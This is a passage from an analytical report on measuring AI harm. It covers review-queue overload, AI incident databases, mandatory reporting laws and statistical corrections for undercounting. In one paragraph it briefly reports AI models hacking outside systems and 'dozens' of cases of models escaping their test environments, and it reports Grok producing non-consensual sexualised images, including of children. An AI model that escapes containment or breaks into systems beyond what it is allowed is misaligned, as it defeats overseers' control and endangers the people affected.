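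To manage the workload, some forces invited suspects to a voluntary interview instead of arresting them. Anyone who measured abuse by counting arrests would therefore miss some of the cases that police investigated, as well as those they didn't. Voluntary interviews can also increase the harm, because police can't impose bail conditions without an arrest, and a suspect can go on contacting children online during the investigation.

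### The US vulnerability database

Overload doesn't have to distort a registry's published total if the registry lists what it hasn't analysed. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a public catalogue of software security flaws. Others submit the flaws, and NIST's analysts used to add details to every entry, such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Security teams use these details to decide what to fix first.

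Submissions to NIST's National Vulnerability Database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025 (NIST, 2026). AI tools that search code for flaws may have contributed, although NIST doesn't give a cause. NIST's analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but a backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference in April 2026, "Our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

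That month NIST stopped trying to analyse everything. It still lists every flaw but gives priority to those that meet certain criteria, and marks the rest as "lowest priority". It also moved the backlogged entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", which it will work on only if it has time. (The backlog contained no flaws from the government's catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit, because NIST had always analysed these first.)

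The number of listed flaws can therefore still be used to count submissions, but statistics based on NIST's analysis are less reliable. NIST tries to analyse the important flaws first, so the average analysed flaw will probably look more severe than the average submitted one, as in any queue sorted by importance.

NIST has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that the submitter has already scored. A researcher who counted only NIST's scores would see a drop in April 2026 for this reason alone.

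When NIST moved old entries to "Not Scheduled", its backlog looked smaller, although nobody had analysed them. But each entry's status is public, so outsiders can still count the ones NIST hasn't analysed and adjust their statistics. NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some potentially high-impact flaws, and users who spot one can email to request an analysis. Outsiders can't count an AI company's unread flags or ask for one to be reviewed, because they don't know the flags exist.

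## Evidence from AI incident databases and mandatory reporting

Tip lines and vulnerability registries get more reports than their staff can handle. By contrast, hardly anyone is required to report to the public databases of AI incidents. These databases rely mostly on the news, and most harm never becomes news, so their counts can be far too low even if the editors have read everything they received.

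### How a case gets into a database

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it qualifies. They accept "an alleged harm or near harm event" that may have involved an AI system (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). Most submissions are news articles. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, often several about the same event. 84% of the submissions came from 123 named contributors, most of whom send in articles they happened to read rather than searching systematically.

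The OECD's monitor uses software instead of contributors to collect incidents. The software takes clusters of related articles from a news service, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant stories. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in the monitor. Some of these are duplicates, because the monitor groups articles over only four days at a time. If a victim's family sues months after the event, news coverage of the lawsuit may be counted as a new incident.

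Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages a case must pass through before it appears in an AI incident database. The examples in the table are invented.

| Stage | What has to happen | A case lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Harm occurs and somebody could notice it | A user never learns that a chatbot's advice was wrong |
| Attribution | Somebody recognises it as an AI failure | A loan applicant doesn't know that software made the decision |
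| Recording | Somebody makes a record, and it survives | A user deletes the conversation |
| Disclosure and reporting | The record reaches somebody who reports it | A company settles the complaint privately |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | No contributor reads the local paper that ran the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | The article describes a trend but no particular case |

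The losses multiply across stages. If half of the cases reaching each of the six stages passed it, the database would contain one in 64 of all cases, or 1.6%. Overworked editors would mainly affect the capture stage. With unlimited time and contributors, every reported case would pass that stage, but the database would still contain only about 3% of all cases.

The stages also favour some kinds of harm over others. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager is likely to get into a database. A credit-scoring model that penalises applicants from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English probably won't, because no single applicant has the evidence or the money to pursue it.

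Rules about what counts as one incident also distort the totals. One faulty system can harm thousands of people in nearly the same way. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to catalogue these repeated harms as "variants" of a known incident. They also discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Editors could count the scandal as one incident or as one for every family. Journalists often make this choice for editors by merging separate events into a single story.

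A search by Mengesha and colleagues shows how much such choices matter. They looked for cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two entries that described a widespread problem.

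The same search is a small test of whether databases miss cases mainly because they have too few editors, since the OECD's monitor has no human editors. The monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues reduced to one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories. The human-edited database had two cases in 2024 and six in 2025. If a shortage of editors were the main reason for missing cases, the automated monitor should have found more than the human-edited database. However, the numbers are tiny, and the search of the monitor covered only certain categories of incident in the United States.

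Combining databases does increase coverage. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and events without actual harm. They ended up with 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 6,129 came only from the OECD's monitor. (The overlap between databases can also help to estimate how many cases all of them missed, a method called capture-recapture.)

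Companies themselves contribute little to the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 incidents against the securities filings of the companies involved and found fewer than 2% of the incidents there. These filings are for investors, so a company can leave out an incident that harms other people but doesn't threaten its own finances.

### A check against compulsory crash reports

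Most kinds of AI harm have no fuller count to compare with an incident database, but self-driving car collisions do. California requires every company that tests self-driving cars on public roads to report collisions to its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days, with penalties for those that don't. The companies must also report their cars' mileage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025.

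They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from public health, according to the level and trend of incidents. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Incidents a month in the AI Incident Database | 0 to 4 |
| Collisions a month reported to the DMV | 0 to 22 |
| Correlation between the two monthly series | 0.12 |
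| Highest correlation when one series is shifted by up to six months | 0.20 |
| Months in which both series gave the same phase | 15% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 10% |
| Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) | 0.06 |

None of the correlations was statistically significant. A method for detecting sudden shifts found five in the DMV's reports and three in the database, and only two coincided. The database did not show the shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, which Abraham and colleagues link to the pandemic and to the suspension of Cruise, one of the main operators. The database alone would have given almost no indication of when collisions were rising or falling.

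Part of the mismatch comes from how Abraham and colleagues set up the comparison. The database's series included incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision, while the DMV's covered neither, so the two would have differed even if the database's records had been perfect. They also describe the comparison as covering 85 months, although its dates span only 74, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

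The kappa slightly understates the agreement. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, which put those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The DMV's series had no months in that phase, so the two could not agree in any of those 46. They agreed in 13 of the other 39 months, compared with about eight expected by chance.

Small numbers would also have weakened the correlation. Suppose that the DMV's count averages *μ* collisions a month with a standard deviation of *σ*, and that the database picks up each one with the same probability *p*. The expected correlation is then

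*pσ* / √(*p*²*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)*μ*).

If *μ* is 10, *σ* is 5 and *p* is 6%, the database gets 0.6 incidents a month, close to its actual average, and the correlation is only 0.37. A constant detected fraction preserves the trend on average, but when the fraction is this small, random variation obscures most of the month-to-month changes. The actual correlation was even lower, at 0.12, which suggests that the probability of an incident entering the database varied or that the two series covered different events.

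Overloaded editors could explain this, but selective news coverage explains the data at least as well. A team working at its limit produces a steady count near its maximum, whereas this series was zero more than half the time. Editors may have neglected crashes because they were busy with other subjects, but the database's capacity was not fixed, since it grew from just over 750 incidents when Paeth and colleagues described it to 1,200 in October 2025.

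Limited news coverage is a simpler explanation for the zeros. Companies have to report minor bumps to the DMV, but few newspapers would write about a scratched bumper. The editors' practice of grouping similar events may also have removed a few entries. The average gap of 170 days between an incident and its reports doesn't show which explanation is right, because late news articles and slow editing would both lengthen it. To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know how many crash submissions were waiting for an editor each month.

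The mileage data show why the amount of use matters. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall. Abraham and colleagues attribute the incidents to more driving rather than worse safety. But the decline in the rate was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27), so the data are also compatible with no change.

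They argue that experts can learn more from the database by reading its reports. From the reports alone, they identified Waymo's first recorded incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these dates marked periods of high risk in the DMV's data. But they already knew the industry's history. In a fairer test, experts would classify a harm whose course they didn't yet know.

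AI incident databases depend on news coverage, but journalists can also draw on the databases. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post stating that deepfake fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later the Guardian ran an article on "industrial scale" fraud that called the post a study, as Abraham and colleagues recount. Such coverage may well prompt journalists to look for more cases and contributors to submit them, so the number of recorded incidents could rise without any increase in fraud.

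### Comparing incidents with AI use

Insurers need to know whether AI is becoming safer per use, which is what deaths per mile driven measure for roads. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* by building an index of incidents and an index of use, both for 2023 to 2025.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases from the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, a series combining OpenAI's enforcement figures, and another combining Anthropic's. The usage index averages the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages sent to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other output that models process, and business spending on access to models, with business spending counted twice. Each series with data for 2023 is set to 1 in its first year.

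By 2025 the incident index was 3.8 and the usage index was 19.3. Incidents per unit of use had therefore fallen to about 20% of their 2023 level. The size of the fall depends heavily on which data series are used.

| Incidents | Use | Period | Incidents per unit of use at the end (start = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four series | All series | 2023–2025 | 20% |
| All except the AI Incident Database | All series | 2023–2025 | 31% |
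| AI Incident Database only | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 9% |
| Lawsuits only | Business spending | 2023–2025 | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation figures | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 88% |

Only the last row compares incidents and use at the same company. It shows a 12% decline in one year, while the main index fell by an average of 56% a year. Trout and colleagues note that better detection could explain the modest decline, because it would have raised OpenAI's count even if harm per message was falling faster.

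They also recalculated the ratio 45 times, each time leaving out one or two series, and it fell in all but one case. It rose sharply when they dropped both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' own figures. They attribute this to missing data for 2023, which is reasonable, since Anthropic reported no abuse material that year and OpenAI's European figures began only in 2024. But the long-term decline therefore rests on news stories and lawsuits, which depend on somebody noticing the harm and making it public.

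Trout and colleagues list biases in both directions. Growing public interest in AI brings more incidents into the database, which makes harm seem to grow faster than it does. As AI becomes routine, each incident attracts less coverage, which has the opposite effect, and they suspect that this second bias is much stronger. Company figures rise when companies invest in detection. The figures also include harm that the companies prevented, so Trout and colleagues argue that the true decline in the ratio is steeper. That follows only if prevented harm's share of the figures grows, because a constant share would raise every year's count by the same proportion.

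The usage index may overstate the growth in use, because newer models generate far more text to answer the same question and Google's figures include the AI built into its search engine. If it does, it also overstates the decline in incidents per use.

If the decline were entirely an illusion and incidents had grown as fast as use, the detected fraction would have fallen by about 80% in two years, for example from 10% to 2%. No measurement rules this out, but it would be a very large drop. If detection fell by less, part of the decline was real. For example, if the detected fraction had halved, incidents per use would still have fallen by about 60%.

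Mengesha and colleagues' work on chatbots and self-harm gives some independent support, because its main estimate doesn't rely on incident counts. They combined the number of chatbot users with OpenAI's figures on how often users talk about suicide and how often its models respond badly.

| Conversations with US users about suicide or self-harm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All such conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
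| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that harm per conversation fell by almost half while total harm rose by two thirds. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold over the same period, so here the database would have exaggerated the growth of harm. Their estimate assumes that users of other chatbots resemble ChatGPT's and that those chatbots respond as well as ChatGPT does. Given the uncertainty they assigned to their inputs, they found only a 59% chance that harm per conversation had fallen while use grew.

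Such an index is also vulnerable to changes in company policy. Anthropic banned more than five times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. If Trout and colleagues extended their index by a year, those bans would raise it steeply, regardless of whether misuse had increased.

### Legal duties to report serious incidents

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on news. The main laws cover different companies and have different deadlines.

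| Law | Who must report | To whom | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | National authorities | 15 days, or less for deaths and critical infrastructure | August 2026 on the original timetable, before the EU moved to postpone its high-risk rules |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025 |
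| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful kind | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The state | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Illinois has since passed a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems include those used in hiring or credit decisions. The code of practice explains how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act.

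Mandatory reporting will not necessarily produce a public count of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues point out that European reports go to different authorities, with no requirement to combine or publish them. California exempts reports from public records requests, according to the bill text posted by the law firm Sidley.

California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a report on these incidents every year, starting on 1 January 2027. Until then, there is no official count of how many have been reported. Neither the office nor the European authorities seem to have published how many staff review the reports.

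The first Californian figure may also be hard to interpret. The report has to cover incidents that the office has "reviewed", according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the office received 60 reports and staff had time to review only 40, the published number could be 40. The figure would be more useful if the office also published how many reports it had received.

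According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, developers must report the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. By comparing the incident date with the dates when the report arrived and staff reviewed it, the office could work out how much of any delay was its own.

For now, far more cases probably go uncounted because they fall outside the legal definition than because there are too few reviewers. In California, harm generally counts as catastrophic only if an incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts only if someone is killed or injured, and the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to harm. With thresholds this high, even a very small office could keep up with developers' reports.

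Members of the public can also file reports through the portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and they may file far more than developers do. According to Cal OES, large developers also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. If the same people handle all these submissions, a surge in public reports could delay the review of a serious report from a developer.

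The definition is so narrow that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 OpenAI hack, one of the first cases of AI models breaking into outside systems (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that September (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and cite "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped their test environments (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

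If California adopts the wider definition, the number of reports will rise even if incidents don't, much as trafficking reports did after the REPORT Act, and the office will have more to read. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices California has to make in implementing SB 53. Reading the most severe reports first would skew the office's records, as in the simulation of an overloaded supervisor.

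### Harms that accumulate gradually

Some harms would go unreported even under a lower threshold, because no single event is serious enough to meet it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) drew up eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response and tested them on ten cases. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but less well for harm that builds up through many minor events.

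At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people every hour without their consent. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, while millions together would score four or five. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no rule for adding up incidents like these. The EU AI Act refers to harm that can spread at scale but doesn't specify how to detect a pattern.

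Psychological harm from chatbots is even harder to record as an incident, because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Usually no one can tell whether one conversation caused a person's distress, so there may be no incident to report even if chatbots make many people slightly worse.

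This finding comes from reading the laws and working through ten chosen cases, not from comparing reports with actual harm, so it can show that the rules leave out a type of harm but not how much of that harm occurs. Even under the criteria that Gomez and colleagues designed, neither the image case nor the psychological one rated "severe" in any category of harm, although both rated moderate in several.

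European financial rules partly address the problem by requiring firms to add up computer failures that have the same cause. Banks also track fraud losses continuously and issue an alert when they exceed a set limit. Gomez and colleagues recommend similar monitoring for AI, with an alert when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally.

Such an alert would have to use a rate that doesn't depend on how many cases reviewers can confirm. If reviewers can confirm at most 800 cases among 40 million conversations a month, the confirmed rate can't exceed 1 in 50,000, so an alert set at 1 in 10,000 would never go off, however common the harm became. An alert based on an estimate of prevalence could still detect the increase.

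## Checking for overload and estimating the harm that was missed

A company can tell from its queue whether overload is distorting its figures, and it can usually estimate how much harm it missed. Outsiders can do some of this if the company publishes the right numbers.

### Signs of overload

| Sign | Why overload causes it | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewed share falls | Flags arrive faster than people can read them | Many users flag the same item |
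| Unread flags get older | The backlog grows | Staff set difficult cases aside for investigation |
| More flags expire unread | The wait exceeds the time the company keeps records | The company keeps records for less time |
| The classifier's threshold rises | Managers match the number of flags to the staff | A new classifier scores on a different scale |
| Confirmed cases jump when staff are added | New reviewers read flags that nobody would have reached | Misuse rises in the same month |

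Raising the threshold can hide the first three signs, so a company also has to keep reading a sample of cases that fall just below it, as U.S. Bank did until 2012.

The most direct test for overload is to add reviewers, and the result is more convincing if the company adds them in weeks chosen at random. If reviewers consistently confirm more cases in those weeks, a coincidental rise in misuse is unlikely to be the reason.

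The extra cases should also be milder if reviewers had been reading the worst flags first. *Incorporating and addressing testing bias within estimates of epidemic dynamics for SARS-CoV-2* (Suhail and Afzal, 2021) presents an epidemic model in which officials have a fixed number of tests a day and favour people with severe symptoms. As testing expands, officials run out of severe cases and find more mild ones. If the average severity of confirmed misuse falls as soon as a review team grows, mild cases were probably going unread before.

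The hit rate can help show whether misuse is rising. Brunner and Chia (2020), in *Confidence in the dynamic spread of epidemics under biased sampling conditions*, simulated an epidemic in which testing doubled midway, from 1,350 to 2,700 tests a day. The number of positive tests jumped even though the epidemic had not, but the share of tests that were positive kept following the true trend. Likewise, the hit rate follows the trend in misuse as long as the classifier and the triage rule don't change.

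The share of tests that come back positive is a poor guide to the level of misuse. Suppose 1% of people are infected and they are ten times as likely as others to be tested. In Brunner and Chia's model, about 9% of tests then come back positive, however many tests officials carry out.

The overall hit rate also can't show whether reviewers are keeping up, as the earlier example of random review illustrated. In a sorted queue, the hit rate among the last flags reviewed each day is a better indicator. If 30% of those are harmful, the next flags in line probably contain plenty of harm too, but if only 1% are, there is probably little left to find. This holds only if the ranking tends to put harmful flags ahead of harmless ones.

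### Random review of part of the queue

A company can estimate the harm in its unread flags by reading a few flags at random, regardless of how urgent they look. If reviewers read *n* of *F* flags and find *h* harmful ones, then

estimated harmful flags = *F* × *h*/*n*.

In the running example, once use has quadrupled, 16,000 flags arrive in a month and reviewers have time for 4,000. Suppose they choose 400 flags at random and find that 80 (20%) are harmful. That implies about 3,200 harmful flags among the 16,000. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/400), or about four percentage points, so the likely range is 2,600 to 3,800. If the monitor's recall is 80%, 3,200 harmful flags imply about 4,000 harm events.

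Reviewers can still spend their other 3,600 reviews on the worst flags. If they then draw the random sample from the remaining 12,400, the estimate is more precise, because they already know how many of the worst flags are real cases. If they confirm 1,500 cases among the worst flags and 55 in a random 400 of the rest, the estimate is 1,500 + 12,400 × 55/400, again about 3,200, but the range narrows to between 2,800 and 3,600.

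The sample must include flags that software closed, flags that expired and flags that staff put aside as too difficult. A sample of flags still in the queue at the end of the month would miss all of these. Measuring a rare type of harm would also take a much larger sample. If 100 of the 16,000 flags concerned a new scam, a random sample of 400 would contain only two or three of them on average.

Random review of flags can't measure harm that was never flagged, so the last step requires knowing recall. If recall were 60% instead of 80%, the same 3,200 harmful flags would imply about 5,300 harm events.

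### Random samples of all use

A company can estimate the rate of harm without knowing recall if it reads a random sample of all conversations, flagged or not. If ten of 100,000 sampled conversations are harmful, the estimated rate is 1 per 10,000, with a 95% range of 0.5 to 1.8. For a service with 40 million conversations, that is roughly 2,000 to 7,000 harmful conversations. But reading the sample at six minutes per conversation would take 10,000 hours, and the team in the example has only 400 hours a month.

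Pinterest reduces the labeling it needs by sampling suspicious posts more often. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the company has run daily for more than a year. Every post has some chance of being sampled, and that chance rises with the post's number of views and its risk score from a classifier. The estimate corrects for the oversampling by dividing each post's contribution by its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, this sampling method found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, for the same number of labels.

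A worse classifier makes such an estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When Dobi and colleagues simulated scores that separated violations from other posts less well, the margin of error grew by up to 63%, while the average error stayed below 0.3%. Relying on the scores too heavily widened the margin of error more. In another simulation, raising the score to the fourth power made it almost three times as wide as it was with the score itself.

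Sampling by score does little to reduce the number of conversations that must be reviewed to estimate the harm that the classifier misses. Suppose that there are 4,000 harm events in 40 million conversations, and that the 1% of conversations with the highest scores contain 90% of them. A random sample of 5,000 of those high-scoring conversations would include about 45 harm events, and finding as many by sampling from all conversations would take about 450,000. The other conversations contain the remaining 400 harm events, but a random sample of 15,000 of them would probably include none. The rule of three would then give a 95% upper bound of about 7,900 missed harm events, nearly 20 times the true number.

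Dobi and colleagues also found that prevalence was only weakly correlated with the number of user reports that Pinterest confirmed, so a company that relied on those reports would have reached a different estimate. A company has to protect the time for labelling its sample, however it draws it, or it will lose the estimate just when it is overloaded, as Facebook did in 2020.

### An outside sample of Grok's images

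Outsiders can draw their own random sample when a system's output is public. In late December 2025, the social media platform X let users use Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit posted pictures with one click. Many users asked Grok to undress the people in the pictures.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) is based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X from 29 December to 8 January. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, and researchers concluded that 101 probably showed children. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images, these counts imply about three million sexualised images, including 23,000 of children.

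The scaling is correct, and with a sample of 20,000, the first figure has little random error, about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children has a wider range relative to its size, from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Labelling mistakes matter much more. CCDH reports that the tool had an F1 score of 95%, which combines its recall with its precision (the share of images labelled sexualised that really were). If all the mistakes were false alarms, the true share would be about 59%, and if they were all misses, it would be about 72%. The total could therefore be from 2.7 to 3.3 million. CCDH could have narrowed this range by publishing the two error rates separately.

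The definition makes an even bigger difference. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe a separate New York Times analysis, which used AI models to examine 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. It found that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images posted in nine days, or 1.8 million, probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The newspaper's estimate was deliberately conservative, while CCDH also counted men and children and included anyone in swimwear. CCDH's figures average 11,400 images an hour, well above the peak of 6,700 that Gomez and colleagues cite, perhaps because their definitions also differ.

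Neither analysis counted harm events. CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it couldn't tell how many of the people shown had consented. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, still calls all three million images non-consensual and treats them as a single incident. Both analyses also left out Grok's app and website, where users could make such images in private.

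Grok's images were unusually easy to measure because they were public and so many of them were sexualised. Outsiders can't sample private conversations, and they would need a far larger sample to measure misuse that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

### Letting software read the sample

A language model can read many more conversations than people can, but its mistakes bias the result. Epidemiologists correct for such mistakes with a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. Let *p* be the share of conversations that the software labels harmful, *r* its recall, and *f* its false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless conversations that it labels harmful. Then

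true rate = (*p* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI models that grade other models' answers. They estimate the two error rates from answers that people have also graded, and their margin of error includes the uncertainty in those rates.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and the software has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In a million conversations, it finds 90 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly labels about 1,000 harmless ones as harmful. The raw rate is 10.9 per 10,000, about eleven times the true rate. The formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or about 1 in 10,000, which matches the true rate.

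The correction is very sensitive to small errors in *f*. The next table shows what happens when the company assumes a false-positive rate of 0.1% but the actual rate differs.

| Actual false-positive rate | Raw rate, per 10,000 | Corrected rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 9.9 | below zero |
| 0.10% | 10.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.11% | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.20% | 20.9 | 12.1 |

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI reviews of scientific papers, sets negative results like the first one to zero. In a report on misuse, a reader could easily take that zero to mean there was no harm.

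The scenario in the last row is plausible, since Meta disclosed that a bug had briefly more than doubled its number of false positives in late 2025. If a bug did the same to the software in the example, the company would report a twelvefold rise in misuse.

Measuring *f* precisely enough takes a lot of human work. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if people labelled 10,000 harmless conversations to measure it, the margin of error would be about 7 per 10,000, when the true rate of harm is only 1 per 10,000. Reducing the margin to 0.5 per 10,000 would take almost two million labels. For harm this rare, it would be better for people to read 100,000 random conversations themselves.

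A solution that takes less work is for people to check only the conversations that the software labels harmful. In the example, they would read 1,090 of the million conversations and confirm 90 as harmful. Dividing 90 by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of 100 harmful conversations, which doesn't depend on the false-positive rate. Pinterest does some of this checking when its measured prevalence rises suddenly. Experts check the posts that contribute most to the estimate before the company accepts the rise as real.

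Low recall remains a problem because, if the software flags nothing, neither the formula nor human review of its flags can recover what it missed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check found no failures, while people confirmed 23 defects.

The software's AI judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the final check didn't use those notes. It failed a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. Zhang and colleagues' figures come from one product and a small number of defects, and they concern quality rather than misuse. Still, an AI company could have the same problem if a model noted signs of misuse and no later step turned those notes into flags.

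Even when the software flags something, the correction is unreliable if *r* and *f* are close. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the denominator is then small, which can make the margin of error very wide.

### Correcting routine counts with random surveys

Large random samples are expensive, while the ordinary queue produces new figures every day. In *Improving local prevalence estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infections using a causal debiasing framework*, Nicholson, Lehmann and colleagues (2021) combined the two kinds of data for COVID-19 in England. Ordinary tests went mainly to people with symptoms, contacts of known cases and health workers, so the share of tests that came back positive was far higher than the share of the population infected. The REACT survey tested people at random, but too few in each area to give precise local figures.

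Nicholson and colleagues measured the bias in ordinary testing as

*δ* = log(odds of a test if infected / odds of a test if not infected).

A *δ* of 3 means that the odds of getting a test are about 20 times as high for infected people as for uninfected people. The researchers estimated *δ* for each of England's nine regions by comparing ordinary test results with the survey, and assumed that it changed gradually over time. They then used each region's *δ* to calculate what level of infection would explain the positive and negative tests in each of its local areas.

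To check the method, they gave the model only the survey's regional totals and compared its local estimates with the survey's local results. Over five rounds of the survey, the average error was at most 0.08 percentage points, and the estimates were more precise than the survey's local figures. When they left out one round completely, the average error for that period was still only 0.05 points.

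A company could use the same method between large samples of its conversations. Suppose a survey in the example finds 4,000 harmful conversations among 40 million, and reviewers have read 800 of them. The odds that a harmful conversation was reviewed are then 800 to 3,200, or 1 to 4. Reviewers also read 3,200 of the nearly 40 million harmless conversations, so the odds for a harmless one are about 1 to 12,500. The odds of review are therefore about 3,100 times higher for a harmful conversation than for a harmless one.

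In a later month without a survey, reviewers read 4,000 flagged conversations and confirm 1,333 as harmful. The other 2,667 were harmless, which puts the odds of review for a harmless conversation at about 1 to 15,000. Multiplying these odds by 3,100 gives odds of about 0.21 for a harmful conversation, or a 17% chance of review. Dividing 1,333 by that chance gives an estimate of about 7,700 harm events. The true number is 8,000, so the estimate reflects almost all of the doubling in harm, while the confirmed count rose by only two thirds.

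The estimate would go wrong if the company changed its classifier or triage rule between surveys, because the old *δ* would no longer apply. A company might also need much larger surveys than epidemiologists do. Brunner and Chia found that 1,000 to 2,000 random tests a day were enough to correct for biased testing. An epidemic can infect several people in every hundred, but if harm events occur in 1 in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 would usually contain none.

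### Overlap between incident lists

Nobody can take a random sample of everything that AI systems do around the world. Capture-recapture, though, can estimate how many incidents two overlapping lists both missed. With *n*₁ events on the first list, *n*₂ on the second and *m* on both,

estimated total = *n*₁*n*₂/*m*.

The name "capture-recapture" comes from biologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by catching, marking and releasing some animals, then catching a second sample. Suppose two lists have 200 and 150 events, with 60 in common. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 150 events, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all events, there are 200/0.4 = 500 in total. The lists contain 290 different events between them, so 210 are on neither list.

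The estimate will be too low if events on one list are more likely than average to be on the other. This is a problem for AI incident databases because they rely on the same news coverage. The table shows how the same three counts could come from 1,000 events.

| | On the first list | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 events in the national news | 120 | 90 | 54 |
| 800 other events | 80 | 60 | 6 |
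| All events | 200 | 150 | 60 |

The lists are independent within each group, but the formula still gives 500 because prominent events are overrepresented on both lists. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) gives a medical example, in which severe cancer cases are more likely to appear in both hospital records and death certificates. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, so incidents at other companies are probably missing from several databases.

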